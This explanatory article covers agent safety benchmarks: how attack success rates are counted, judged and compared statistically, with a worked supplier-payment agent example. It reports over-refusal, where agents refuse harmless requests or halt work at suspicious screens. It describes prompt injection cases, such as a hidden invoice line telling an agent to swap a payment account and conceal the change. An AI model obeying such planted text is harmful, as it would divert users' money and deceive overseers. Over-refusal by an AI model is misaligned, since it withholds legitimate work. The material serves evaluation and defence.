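# How safety benchmark scores inform model choice and runtime guardrails for AI agents

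## How agent developers use safety scores

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps by calling tools such as email, a web browser or a database. Tools let the model change things outside the conversation, so a failure can result in a deleted file or a wrong payment, not just bad text. Researchers and companies have built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that measure how often a model or an agent does something harmful. Developers consult the scores when they build agents.

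Most agent developers do not train their own models. They rent a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download a released one, and write the software around it. Their safety decisions are therefore which model to use and which guardrails to put around it, and they use safety scores to help make both.

### What an agent consists of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the maker of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning, and developers call it the backbone model when discussing it separately from the rest of the agent. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "scaffolding" instead in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*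 (2026). The tools are the services the model can call, and the environment is the files, websites and systems it can reach. Permissions apply separately to each kind of action. In Anthropic's products, a user can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation.

A firm might use an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent can search the accounts inbox, open attachments, look up and edit supplier records, and draft bank payments. It cannot release a payment until someone in the accounts department approves it. On Thursday, a clerk asks it to prepare the week's supplier payments.

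The harness combines the clerk's request with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool, then sends this combined input, called the context, to the model. The model can't open the inbox itself, so it returns a tool call, a short piece of text in a set format that requests every unread message with an attachment. The harness checks the permission, runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. The context now includes an invoice for €4,200 from a packaging supplier, and the model's next output requests that supplier's record. After receiving the record, the model compares the invoice with the order and requests a draft payment to the account on file. The loop repeats for each invoice until the model produces a closing summary or the harness reaches its step limit. The clerk then reviews the drafts and releases them.

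*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop formally. The model is a function m that turns the context at step t into an output, O(t) = m(C(t)). A processing function f in the harness carries out any tool calls in the output and builds the next context, C(t+1) = f(O(t), C(t), t). A stopping condition ends the loop. A developer who rents a model chooses m and writes f. In this description, the model keeps nothing between steps, so its output depends only on the current context, which combines the developer's rules, the clerk's request and a stranger's email in one input.

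### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that operated a web browser for its users, sorts harms by whether they start with the user, a website the agent visits, or the model. The payment agent can cause harm in all three ways.

A manager might ask an agent to register a supplier that the manager secretly owns, and to split its invoices so that each stays below the amount that requires a second signature. Obeying the user would do harm, so the safe response is to refuse. The agent has to refuse in its actions as well as its words. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that declines to describe malicious software but will run a command that downloads and starts it.

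The harm may also come from prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model reads. The injection is direct when the attacker addresses the model as its user. For example, if the firm opened a help chat to suppliers, one could tell the agent to ignore its rules and list rival suppliers' prices. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in a document, a web page or the output of a tool. A thief who had broken into the packaging supplier's mailbox could add a line in white type at the foot of the invoice, telling the agent to replace the account number on file with the thief's before paying and to leave the change out of the summary. The clerk would not see the line and would have asked for nothing improper.

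NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes such a case as two competing tasks, the user task (prepare the payments) and the injection task (change the account number). An agent that completes the injection task has been hijacked. Safe behaviour here means completing only the user task. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious line protects the money, but it also lets anyone who can email the firm halt its payments.

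Indirect injection works because the agent's trusted instructions and the untrusted data share one input, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. NIST groups this with earlier computer security problems in which a system mixes commands with data. Bazinska and colleagues doubt that a patch can remove it, since the same ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes the models useful. They define a vulnerability broadly, as any case in which an attacker who controls part of the context can manipulate the model's output. This would include an invoice that prints the attacker's account number but contains no instructions, which a filter that searches for planted commands would miss.

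The remaining harms don't require an attacker. The agent may pay the right sum to the wrong company because two suppliers have similar names, or pay one invoice twice. Li and colleagues distinguish these execution errors from cases where the agent breaks a rule in pursuit of its goal. For example, an agent told to clear every invoice by Friday may skip comparing each invoice with the order. They also describe a failure caused by summarizing the context. Many harnesses replace the older part of the context with a summary when it grows too long, and if the summary omits the words "confirm before acting", the agent carries on without the rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points to small errors that compound over many steps.

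Chatbots have some of these faults too, but a person usually decides whether to act on their output. Li and colleagues stress that a filter can block a harmful sentence, but nothing can undo a sent email or a cleared transfer.

The three sources call for different behaviour from the model. It should refuse the dishonest manager, ignore the planted line and continue the task, and stop to ask when two suppliers look alike. Training a model to refuse more readily does not necessarily make it better at noticing a doctored invoice, so a test of one behaviour is weak evidence about the others.

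### Three decisions

A benchmark has a set of test cases, a procedure for running a model or an agent through them, and a rule for scoring the outcome. The resulting safety score is often an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A guardrail is a check or restriction outside the model that acts while the agent runs, such as a clerk's approval before money leaves the account.

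Developers rely on benchmarks partly because the alternatives are expensive. Skilled manual testers can tailor their attacks to an agent, but few small firms employ any. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It says the results should help organisations decide what to buy and how to use it, but that benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

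The first use is to choose a model. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, a developer can sort a catalogue of models by quality, safety, cost or speed, compare up to three side by side, and plot quality against safety on a chart. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, suggests using the chart to find either the model with the lowest attack success rate at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that meets a safety threshold.

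These rules can pick different models from the same table. Suppose model A has a quality score of 0.80 and an attack success rate of 4%, while model B has 0.86 and 9%. A developer who wants the safest model with a quality score of at least 0.75 would pick A. One who wants the highest-quality model with an attack success rate under 10% would pick B. Which rule to use and where to set the limits depend on how much a successful attack would harm the firm, which the table doesn't show.

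Developers also use scores to find the attack categories in which a model is weak. An attack category is a group of attacks that share a route in, a technique or a goal. Bazinska and colleagues combine two routes, direct and indirect, with six goals: stealing data, inserting content, manipulating decisions, denying service, compromising systems or tools, and bypassing content rules. A developer can check which of the twelve combinations the payment agent is exposed to. It is plainly exposed to indirect manipulation of decisions, since any supplier can send an invoice. It is also exposed to indirect data theft if it can send email as well as read it.

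An overall score hides such differences and counts all successful attacks equally. NIST contrasts a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email with one that sends out a large amount of the user's data. The second attack may warrant its own guardrail even if it rarely succeeds, while the first may not even if it often does.

The last decision is how much protection to run. Guardrails add expense and delay, and they block some legitimate work. A firm that trusts its model's score might let the agent release payments under €500 by itself and require the clerk's approval only for larger ones. With a weaker model, it might require approval for every payment. Requiring more approvals is not always safer, though. Anthropic notes that users who face a stream of permission requests sometimes stop paying attention to them, so a clerk who clicks "approve" forty times a morning may miss errors.

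To choose between A and B, the firm only needs to know which is safer. To find weak categories, it needs separate results for each category. To decide how much protection to add, it needs an accurate failure rate, which makes this the most demanding use of the score. If every model fails ten percentage points more often in practice than on the benchmark, A is still safer than B, but the firm's estimate of how many doctored invoices will get past the model is far too low.

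### From a better score to a choice of model

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a higher benchmark score rarely leads directly to a practical conclusion such as which model to build on. Evaluators extend a result to new cases, read it as a sign of some ability, apply it to another system and add assumptions about how people will review the output, and each step needs its own evidence. Separate pieces of evidence may also not combine. In Reynolds's legal research example, a benchmark and a study of real use can both be sound but irrelevant to each other.

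*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) starts from a similar idea in testing theory, that validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, not of the test. A benchmark can therefore support one conclusion but not another. The remedy is to state the intended conclusion and list what must be true for the score to support it. For a developer choosing a backbone model, the list has five premises.

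1. The score counts the harm that matters. Foundry's safety ranking uses HarmBench, a collection of prompts that request harmful content, such as help with computer crime or chemical weapons. According to Microsoft's documentation, the test sends these prompts directly, without any attack technique, and with the platform's guardrails off. That bears on whether a model obeys a harmful user. It has little bearing on a firm whose main worry is a doctored invoice.

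2. The difference is more than chance. A model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, and any benchmark holds only a sample of the attacks that someone could write. A lead of two points may disappear when the developer runs the test again.

3. The difference carries over from the test set-up to the developer's own agent. A United Nations University publication on agent harnesses argues that testing a model alone is not sufficient, because what gets deployed is the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and control loop. The payment agent has its own instructions and its own inbox, and a model that resists planted commands in a test harness may be easier to mislead there.

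4. Other tests of the same risk would agree. If two benchmarks for indirect prompt injection put A and B in opposite orders, the developer's choice depends on which one the developer happened to consult. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that no rigorous, standardised way existed to compare agents on their resistance to prompt injection, and that each company tested with its own methods.

5. The difference holds in deployment and against attackers who adapt. Many benchmarks replay attacks that someone wrote in advance. A thief whose first invoice fails can reword it and send another. OpenAI cautions in its report on Operator that even a perfect test result does not guarantee the same performance in real use.

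A developer who is 90% sure of each premise, given those before it, should be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9 to the fifth power). The benchmark is still a reason to prefer A, but a weaker one than the gap in scores suggests, and a large difference in cost or quality might reasonably outweigh it. A could be safer even if the fourth premise fails, because a second benchmark that ranks A lower may itself be faulty. But that possibility is little help to a developer who cannot tell which benchmark is at fault. The following sections test the premises one at a time and then discuss guardrails.

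## What a safety score counts

The first of the five premises is that a safety score counts the harm that matters to the developer. The score can guide the choice of a model only if this is true. Most agent benchmarks report an attack success rate (ASR), but they differ in which runs they include, how many tries the attacker gets, how far an attack must go to succeed, and who decides whether it did. An ASR of 10% on one benchmark can therefore mean something quite different from 10% on another.

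### Which runs go into the denominator

The plain version divides by every run:

ASR = unsafe runs / all runs

Suppose a benchmark hides an instruction on the second page of an invoice. Some agents will draft the payment from the first page and never open the second. Plain ASR counts those runs in the model's favour, although the model resisted nothing. A conditional version leaves them out:

conditional ASR = unsafe runs / (unsafe runs + safe runs in which the agent met the attack)

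*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions, which came to 68.00% and 75.75% over 6,560 runs. The two versions can also rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| | All runs | Runs that met the attack | Unsafe runs | Plain ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 100 | 90 | 27 | 27% | 30% |

Model A seldom reads the planted instruction, but follows it half the time when it does. If the firm's own agent will read every page of every invoice, B is the better choice. Plain ASR is the better guide only if A would also skip pages in the firm's agent, and then A might miss a legitimate change of terms on page two. However, conditional ASR does not compare the models on the same cases, and the 40 attacks that A read may have been the easy ones.

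Benchmarks contain attacks that the agent can miss. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a web browser. One of its harmless user tasks is to comment "we are working on it" on an issue in a software project. The injection is in the issue's description, but *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the comment without reading the description. Its version of the task makes the correct comment depend on the description. The position of the injection also matters. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), each extra turn before the planted text appeared cut the odds of a successful attack by roughly two-thirds, over the first three positions. In five of the 20 scenarios, the attack never succeeded at any position.

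Some runs produce invalid output, which the scorer can't read. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives a model a tool result containing a planted instruction and checks how the model reacts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did so on 297. Among valid outputs, the attack succeeded against Llama 68.1% of the time and against Gemini 29.0%. If every invalid output counts as safe, the rates become 26.3% and 28.7%, and Llama looks slightly safer. If every invalid output counts as a successful attack, Llama's rate is 87.7%. Weaker models tended to produce more invalid output, so the choice of how to count it tends to affect their scores more.

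Scores can also differ in the unit they count. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the denominator is every chat participants held with a model, including chats they never submitted as successes. This gives a rate per human attempt, which falls when participants are still experimenting. It isn't comparable with the share of prepared test cases that succeed.

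### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate ASR@1 as the expected share of cases on which a single attempt succeeds, and ASR@N as the expected share on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The paper's cases are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse, but the same arithmetic applies to prompt injections.

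If each attempt has the same chance p of success on every case, independently of the others, then ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 10% chance, at least one of five attempts succeeds on 41% of cases (1 − 0.9^5). But a 10% average can also come from attempts that always succeed on one case in ten and never on the rest. ASR@N then stays at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes.

Published results lie in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally easy to break, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the later Claude Opus 4.6, working through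 a graphical interface without safeguards. Its rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, whereas with equal chances it would have passed 99% by about the 24th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts.

Feng and colleagues model this spread by giving each case its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of cases that survive every attempt then shrinks as a power of N:

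1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts the evaluator made, and α is smaller when more cases are nearly immune, which makes the success rate climb more slowly. With 100 attempts per case, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. As a rough illustration, the surviving share for Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, a factor of 0.56. If it fell by the same factor with the next tenfold increase, about 21% would survive 1,000 attempts and the success rate would be near 79%.

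The number of attempts can also change which attack works better or which model resists attacks better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that simple random alterations to a prompt did worse than a more elaborate method on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise the injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates were 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5.

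A published score marked "k=5" is therefore ambiguous, because the evaluators may have averaged five runs to reduce noise or counted a case as broken if at least one of five attacks succeeded. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a stricter rule that counts a case as broken only if all k attacks succeed, which shows how reliably an attack works. The three rules give very different scores for the first model below and the same score for the second.

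| | Average of five | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every case | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| One case in ten always fails, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who finds "10%, k=5" on a leaderboard can at least work out limits on the attack success rate, if attempts are independent. If 10% is the average success rate per attempt, an attacker with five tries will succeed in between 10% and 41% of cases. If 10% is the share of cases where at least one of five attempts succeeds, the success rate for a single try is between 2% and 10%.

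"Five attempts" might mean one text sent five times, five separately written texts, or one text revised after each failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose the number of attempts beforehand, report both the per-attempt and cumulative rates, and state how much the attempts differed.

### Agents too weak to do harm

An agent that falls for an injection may still fail to carry out the attacker's task. In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues measured the two steps separately. Their intermediate rate counts runs in which the agent was diverted towards the attacker's goal at any point, and their end-to-end rate counts runs in which it achieved that goal. Testing models such as GPT-4o and o1, they diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but no agent completed the attacker's task in more than about one case in six. Agents got lost partway through the tasks, most of which took several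 steps, such as opening a settings page, creating an access key and sending it to an outside address.

Those models are now old, and low end-to-end rates on WASP now have a different explanation. *ceLLMate* (2025) attributes the low rates of newer models to training against prompt injection, which WASP's fixed attacks are too weak to overcome. A developer who sees only the end-to-end rate can't tell whether a model ignored the attack or tried to obey it and failed.

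More recent benchmarks still show both kinds. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in the files and program output that agents met while doing software tasks. Each run was scored by a language model, which read the record and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and by a program that looked for concrete results, such as a stolen file. For Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, the judge's rate was 29.9% and the program's was 16.2%. For GPT-5, the rates were 26.3% and 25.8%. The small model most likely began many attacks it couldn't finish, since it completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks by the judge's count. In a sample of runs that only the judge had flagged, the researchers mostly found partial compliance. GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as part of the job and carried it out along with the original task.

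*When the Manual Lies* (2026) hid malicious instructions in the descriptions that tell an agent how to use its tools. The five most capable models carried them out in over 89% of cases, while Qwen3 32B sometimes failed to because it couldn't follow the steps. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a November study of coding agents that act on the physical world, attacks succeeded against GPT-6-Sol in 91.43% of episodes and against GPT-6.1-Terra in 80.00%. The study attributes the gap to the stronger agent's ability to finish the tasks it starts. But that comparison covers only two models, and Nguyen and colleagues found no general rule that stronger models are easier to attack. Across 16 models, attack success had a weak negative correlation (−0.28) with scores on a general knowledge test.

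The test set-up may also limit what an agent can do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged attack rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut its runs short. AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful multi-step tasks, scores how much of each task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, as Wang and colleagues note. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models they compared, but it had trouble producing valid output on InjecAgent, so its safety score may reflect caution, lack of skill or both.

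An agent's inability to carry out an attack protects a firm while it lasts, but it gives little protection when the agent handles payments. Changing a supplier's account number takes about two tool calls, and any model that can prepare the week's payments can do that. The protection also disappears when the developer moves to a stronger model or improves the tools. Testers can detect this inability by giving the agent harmless tasks that are as long as the attacks and use the same tools. If the agent fails those too, its low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence that it would resist an attack it could carry out.

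### Who decides that a run was unsafe

Benchmarks use fixed rules, the final state of the system, or another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. A rule might look for a particular word in the agent's reply or a call to a forbidden tool. Even simple rules need careful definition. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to resist injection, includes a test in which the attacker tries to make the model output a certain "witness word". Earlier versions of the work accepted that string of letters anywhere in the reply, even inside a longer word, while the current version requires the word itself. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, *Meta-SecAlign* counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the malicious tool. *Heads of Security* (2026) instead checks the final state of the environment.

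These rules can give different results for the payment agent. If it tries to change the supplier's account number but the database rejects the edit, a check on tool calls records a success for the attacker, while a check on the final state doesn't. A state check also finds only what its designer thought to look for, so it would miss an agent that left the supplier record alone but emailed the firm's bank details to the attacker. It can also attribute ordinary work to the attack. In INFUSE, some runs triggered the program's check because the agent had used a command it would have used without the attack.

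A language model acting as judge can read the whole record and detect harm that nobody listed in advance, but it makes mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their main judge and compared it with human labels on 219 runs. Of the runs it flagged, human reviewers labelled 70.6% as compromised (its precision), and it found 60.0% of the compromised runs (its recall). When it scored 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict on 90.2%. A majority vote of three judges from different companies had a precision of 93.0% and a recall of 95.2%. The researchers deliberately included many runs on which the judges disagreed in the labelled sample, so the single judge's errors are probably less common over the full benchmark.

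If p is the true attack success rate, s the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then

measured ASR = s × p + f × (1 − p)

For safe models, most of the measured attack success rate can be false alarms. If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, a model with a true rate of 4% scores 8.4%, and one with a true rate of 2% scores 6.7%. Halving the true rate lowers the score by only about a fifth.

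The ranking of models stays the same if the judge treats them all alike, but it may not. GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own family. The choice between a judge and a program matters more. In INFUSE, GPT-5.4 was slightly safer than Gemma-3-27B by the judge's count (12.6% against 13.8%), but GPT-5.4's rate was twice Gemma-3-27B's by the program's count (19.6% against 9.8%). The two counts measure different events and both contain errors, so neither is simply correct. The program's count is more useful to a developer worried about lasting damage, if the program checks for that damage.

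### A benchmark that rewards a constant answer

R-Judge tests a model in the role of judge. It presents stored records of agents at work and asks whether each was safe or unsafe, which is relevant to a developer who wants one model to monitor another. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the "unsafe" label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wang and colleagues worked out what a model would score by answering "unsafe" every time. It would catch every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that really are unsafe, written π. Substituting gives

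F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In the current release of R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so π = 0.527 and the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored 0.702, only 0.012 more than the constant answer, because it missed a larger share of the unsafe ones.

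A model that labels every record "unsafe" can earn a high F1 because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. F1 also depends on the mix of records. If 90% of them were unsafe, this model would score 0.947. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems by averaging the shares of unsafe and safe records that a model labels correctly. Always answering "unsafe" then scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing, while o3-mini scores 0.76. A developer choosing a monitor needs to know both shares, because a monitor that always answered "unsafe" would stop every payment the firm tried to make.

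### An agent that refuses everything

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% but completes no legitimate tasks. ASR therefore means little without utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Heads of Security reports utility both without an attack (clean utility) and under attack. The difference measures how much work an attacker can disrupt even without achieving the injected goal.

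An agent can resist attacks and still fail to complete many of its tasks. *Conartist* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 41.67% of its tasks overall and none under openly worded attacks, because it stopped work when a screen looked suspicious. In INFUSE, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a judged attack rate of 8.4%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. GPT-5 had a higher attack rate, 26.3%, but completed 94.3% of its tasks under attack. Defences around the model can produce the same pattern. *CapLite* (2026) describes one that stopped every attack in 13,935 episodes, but utility under attack was 29.0%, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent.

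Even together, ASR and utility under attack don't show exactly how often an agent does the user's task and also resists the attack. If an agent has an ASR of 10% and a utility under attack of 80%, that share could be anywhere from 70% to 80% of runs, depending on how many of the hijacked runs also completed the task. In AGENTS4D, two-thirds of all runs were hijacked and also completed the task. A benchmark can remove this uncertainty by publishing the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and resisted the attack.

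Refusals need to be measured separately from other task failures, because an agent may fail a task from inability as well as caution. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Wang and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones written to look dangerous. Every model they tested refused at least 83% of the openly harmful prompts, so those prompts did little to distinguish the models. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts, o3-mini refused 30%, and the others refused no more than 15%. The payment agent might over-refuse by rejecting a pest control firm's invoice because it mentions poison. XSTest uses only single prompts, so a developer would need to test the agent on similar harmless invoices to see whether it rejects them.

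Finally, a bare ASR leaves out severity. BrowseSafe++ separates attacks that change only the agent's answer from those that change an application's state. With up to 64 revised attempts, attackers achieved 40.57% of the answer goals against Claude Sonnet 5 but only 7.90% of the state-changing ones. The rates were 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, and 97.00% and 91.41% for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Sonnet 5's overall rate was a little under half of GPT-5.5's, but its rate for state-changing attacks was closer to a quarter of GPT-5.5's.

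Weighting attacks by their cost can reverse a ranking. Suppose the payment agent faces equal numbers of two attacks, one that corrupts its closing summary and costs the clerk €50 in time, and one that diverts a €4,200 payment. The summary attack succeeds 10% of the time against model A and 20% against model B. The payment attack succeeds 6% of the time against A and 2% against B. A has the lower overall ASR, 8% against 11%, but its expected loss per attack, before the clerk's review, is €128.50, compared with €47 for B. A firm that saw only the ASRs would choose A. No benchmark can supply the costs, because they are specific to the firm.

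## When one model's score is really better than another's

A benchmark can measure the right harm and still rank one model above another by chance. Developers can check for this with fairly simple statistics if they know how many test cases each score is based on.

### The FrontierBreach leaderboard

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard of 22 models in November 2026, measures how often attacks succeed against agents doing office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The test cases start from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which built tasks from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations and published 220 of them. PromptArmor's software inserts attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real use. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without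 permission. Every model ran at medium effort, a setting for how much it reasons before it acts.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the highest, 91.4%. PromptArmor sells risk assessment and monitoring of AI products, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. That is more reason to doubt how high the rates are than how the models rank, since the firm has no obvious stake in which model does best.

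The leaderboard's note "k=5" can mean several things, as the previous section explained, but the scores narrow them down. All 22 scores match whole counts out of 210, from 5 for Carbon to 192 for Grok 4.5. An average over five runs of 210 cases would be a count out of 1,050, and it is very unlikely that all 22 of those counts would happen to be multiples of five. More likely, either each of 210 cases received a single verdict, or PromptArmor ran 42 cases five times each. PromptArmor writes that attacks succeeded in 34.9% of "test cases" across the original 21 models, which fits 210 cases better. The calculations below assume 210 separate cases, except those for the 42-case alternative.

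### Confidence intervals for rare events

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible cases. The score is then an estimate of the rate in that population, and its standard error gives the typical size of the sampling error. For a score p from n independent cases,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Carbon's standard error is 1.05 percentage points, so its interval runs from 0.3% to 4.4%.

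This formula works badly for small samples and for rates near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that the interval has no width at all when no attack succeeds, which would imply certainty that the model is immune. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

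[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For low scores, the Wilson interval extends further above the score than below it, and it never goes below zero.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 210 | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% | 1.0% to 5.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 4.3% | 2.3% to 7.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 7.6% | 4.7% to 12.0% |
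| Claude Fable 5.2 | 21 | 10.0% | 6.6% to 14.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 192 | 91.4% | 86.9% to 94.5% |

PromptArmor reports a margin of ±2.2 points for Carbon. The upper end of the range matters most to a developer worried about attacks, and PromptArmor's is 4.6%, nearly a point lower than the Wilson interval's.

When no attack succeeds in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the model's true attack success rate is about 3/n. A model with true rate p resists all n attacks with probability (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a perfect record on 210 cases could therefore still have a true rate of about 1.4%. After 20 cases the limit is about 15%, so a perfect score on a small test, or on one small attack category, is weak evidence that the true rate is low.

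### Comparing two models on the same cases

Carbon's interval overlaps with both Argon's and Astra's, but overlap alone doesn't show whether a difference is real. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which compares the models' results case by case. Some attacks are hard for every model to resist and others are easy, and pairing removes this shared variation.

For results that are either success or failure, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It counts only the cases where the attack succeeded against one model and failed against the other. If the two models are equally vulnerable, each of these cases is equally likely to favor either model. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed under that assumption, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

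The leaderboard's totals don't show how many successful attacks two models had in common, but we can calculate the extremes. If no attack succeeded against both Carbon and Argon, the models differ on 14 cases, split 5 to 9. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 42% of the time. If all five attacks that succeeded against Carbon also succeeded against Argon, the models differ on only four cases, all in Carbon's favour. A fair coin would give a split that uneven 13% of the time.

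| Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon | p if no successful attacks in common | p if all five in common |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 |

So the data can separate first place from third, but not from second, whatever the overlap. For Argon against Astra, p could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.23, depending on the results for individual cases. Some evaluators publish these results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page has a grid of 29 agents and 1,081 test items, with 74% of the cells filled, so a developer can compare any two agents on the items that both attempted.

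### How many cases a small difference needs

Evaluators can work out in advance how large a benchmark must be. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ (this chance is the test's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each model faces its own sample of cases, the number needed per model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

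The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen false alarm risk and power. Telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 cases per model. With 210 cases each, a model with a true rate of 2.4% would have an 80% chance of scoring significantly better than a rival only if the rival's true rate were about 8.6% or higher.

Running both models on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. About 400 shared cases are enough if every attack that succeeds against the 2% model also succeeds against the 4% model, but sharing cases doesn't help if the models fall for entirely different attacks. Miller's example, which uses graded scores and a three-point difference, needs 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Agent tests are slower and more expensive to run than quiz questions, so many will have fewer than 1,000 cases. Evaluators can still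 report the smallest difference their test could have detected.

### Cases that are not independent

All these calculations treat each case as independent evidence, which it may not be. If an evaluator makes five cases by inserting five attacks into the bond portfolio task, an agent that reads the portfolio file carelessly may fail all five. GDPval's public set averages five tasks per occupation, and tasks from one occupation may also share documents or habits of work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times.

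Statisticians call such groups clusters. A common approximation for the number of independent cases that clustered data are worth is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 210 cases in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark is worth 70 independent cases, and its standard errors are 1.7 times as large as the simple formula gives.

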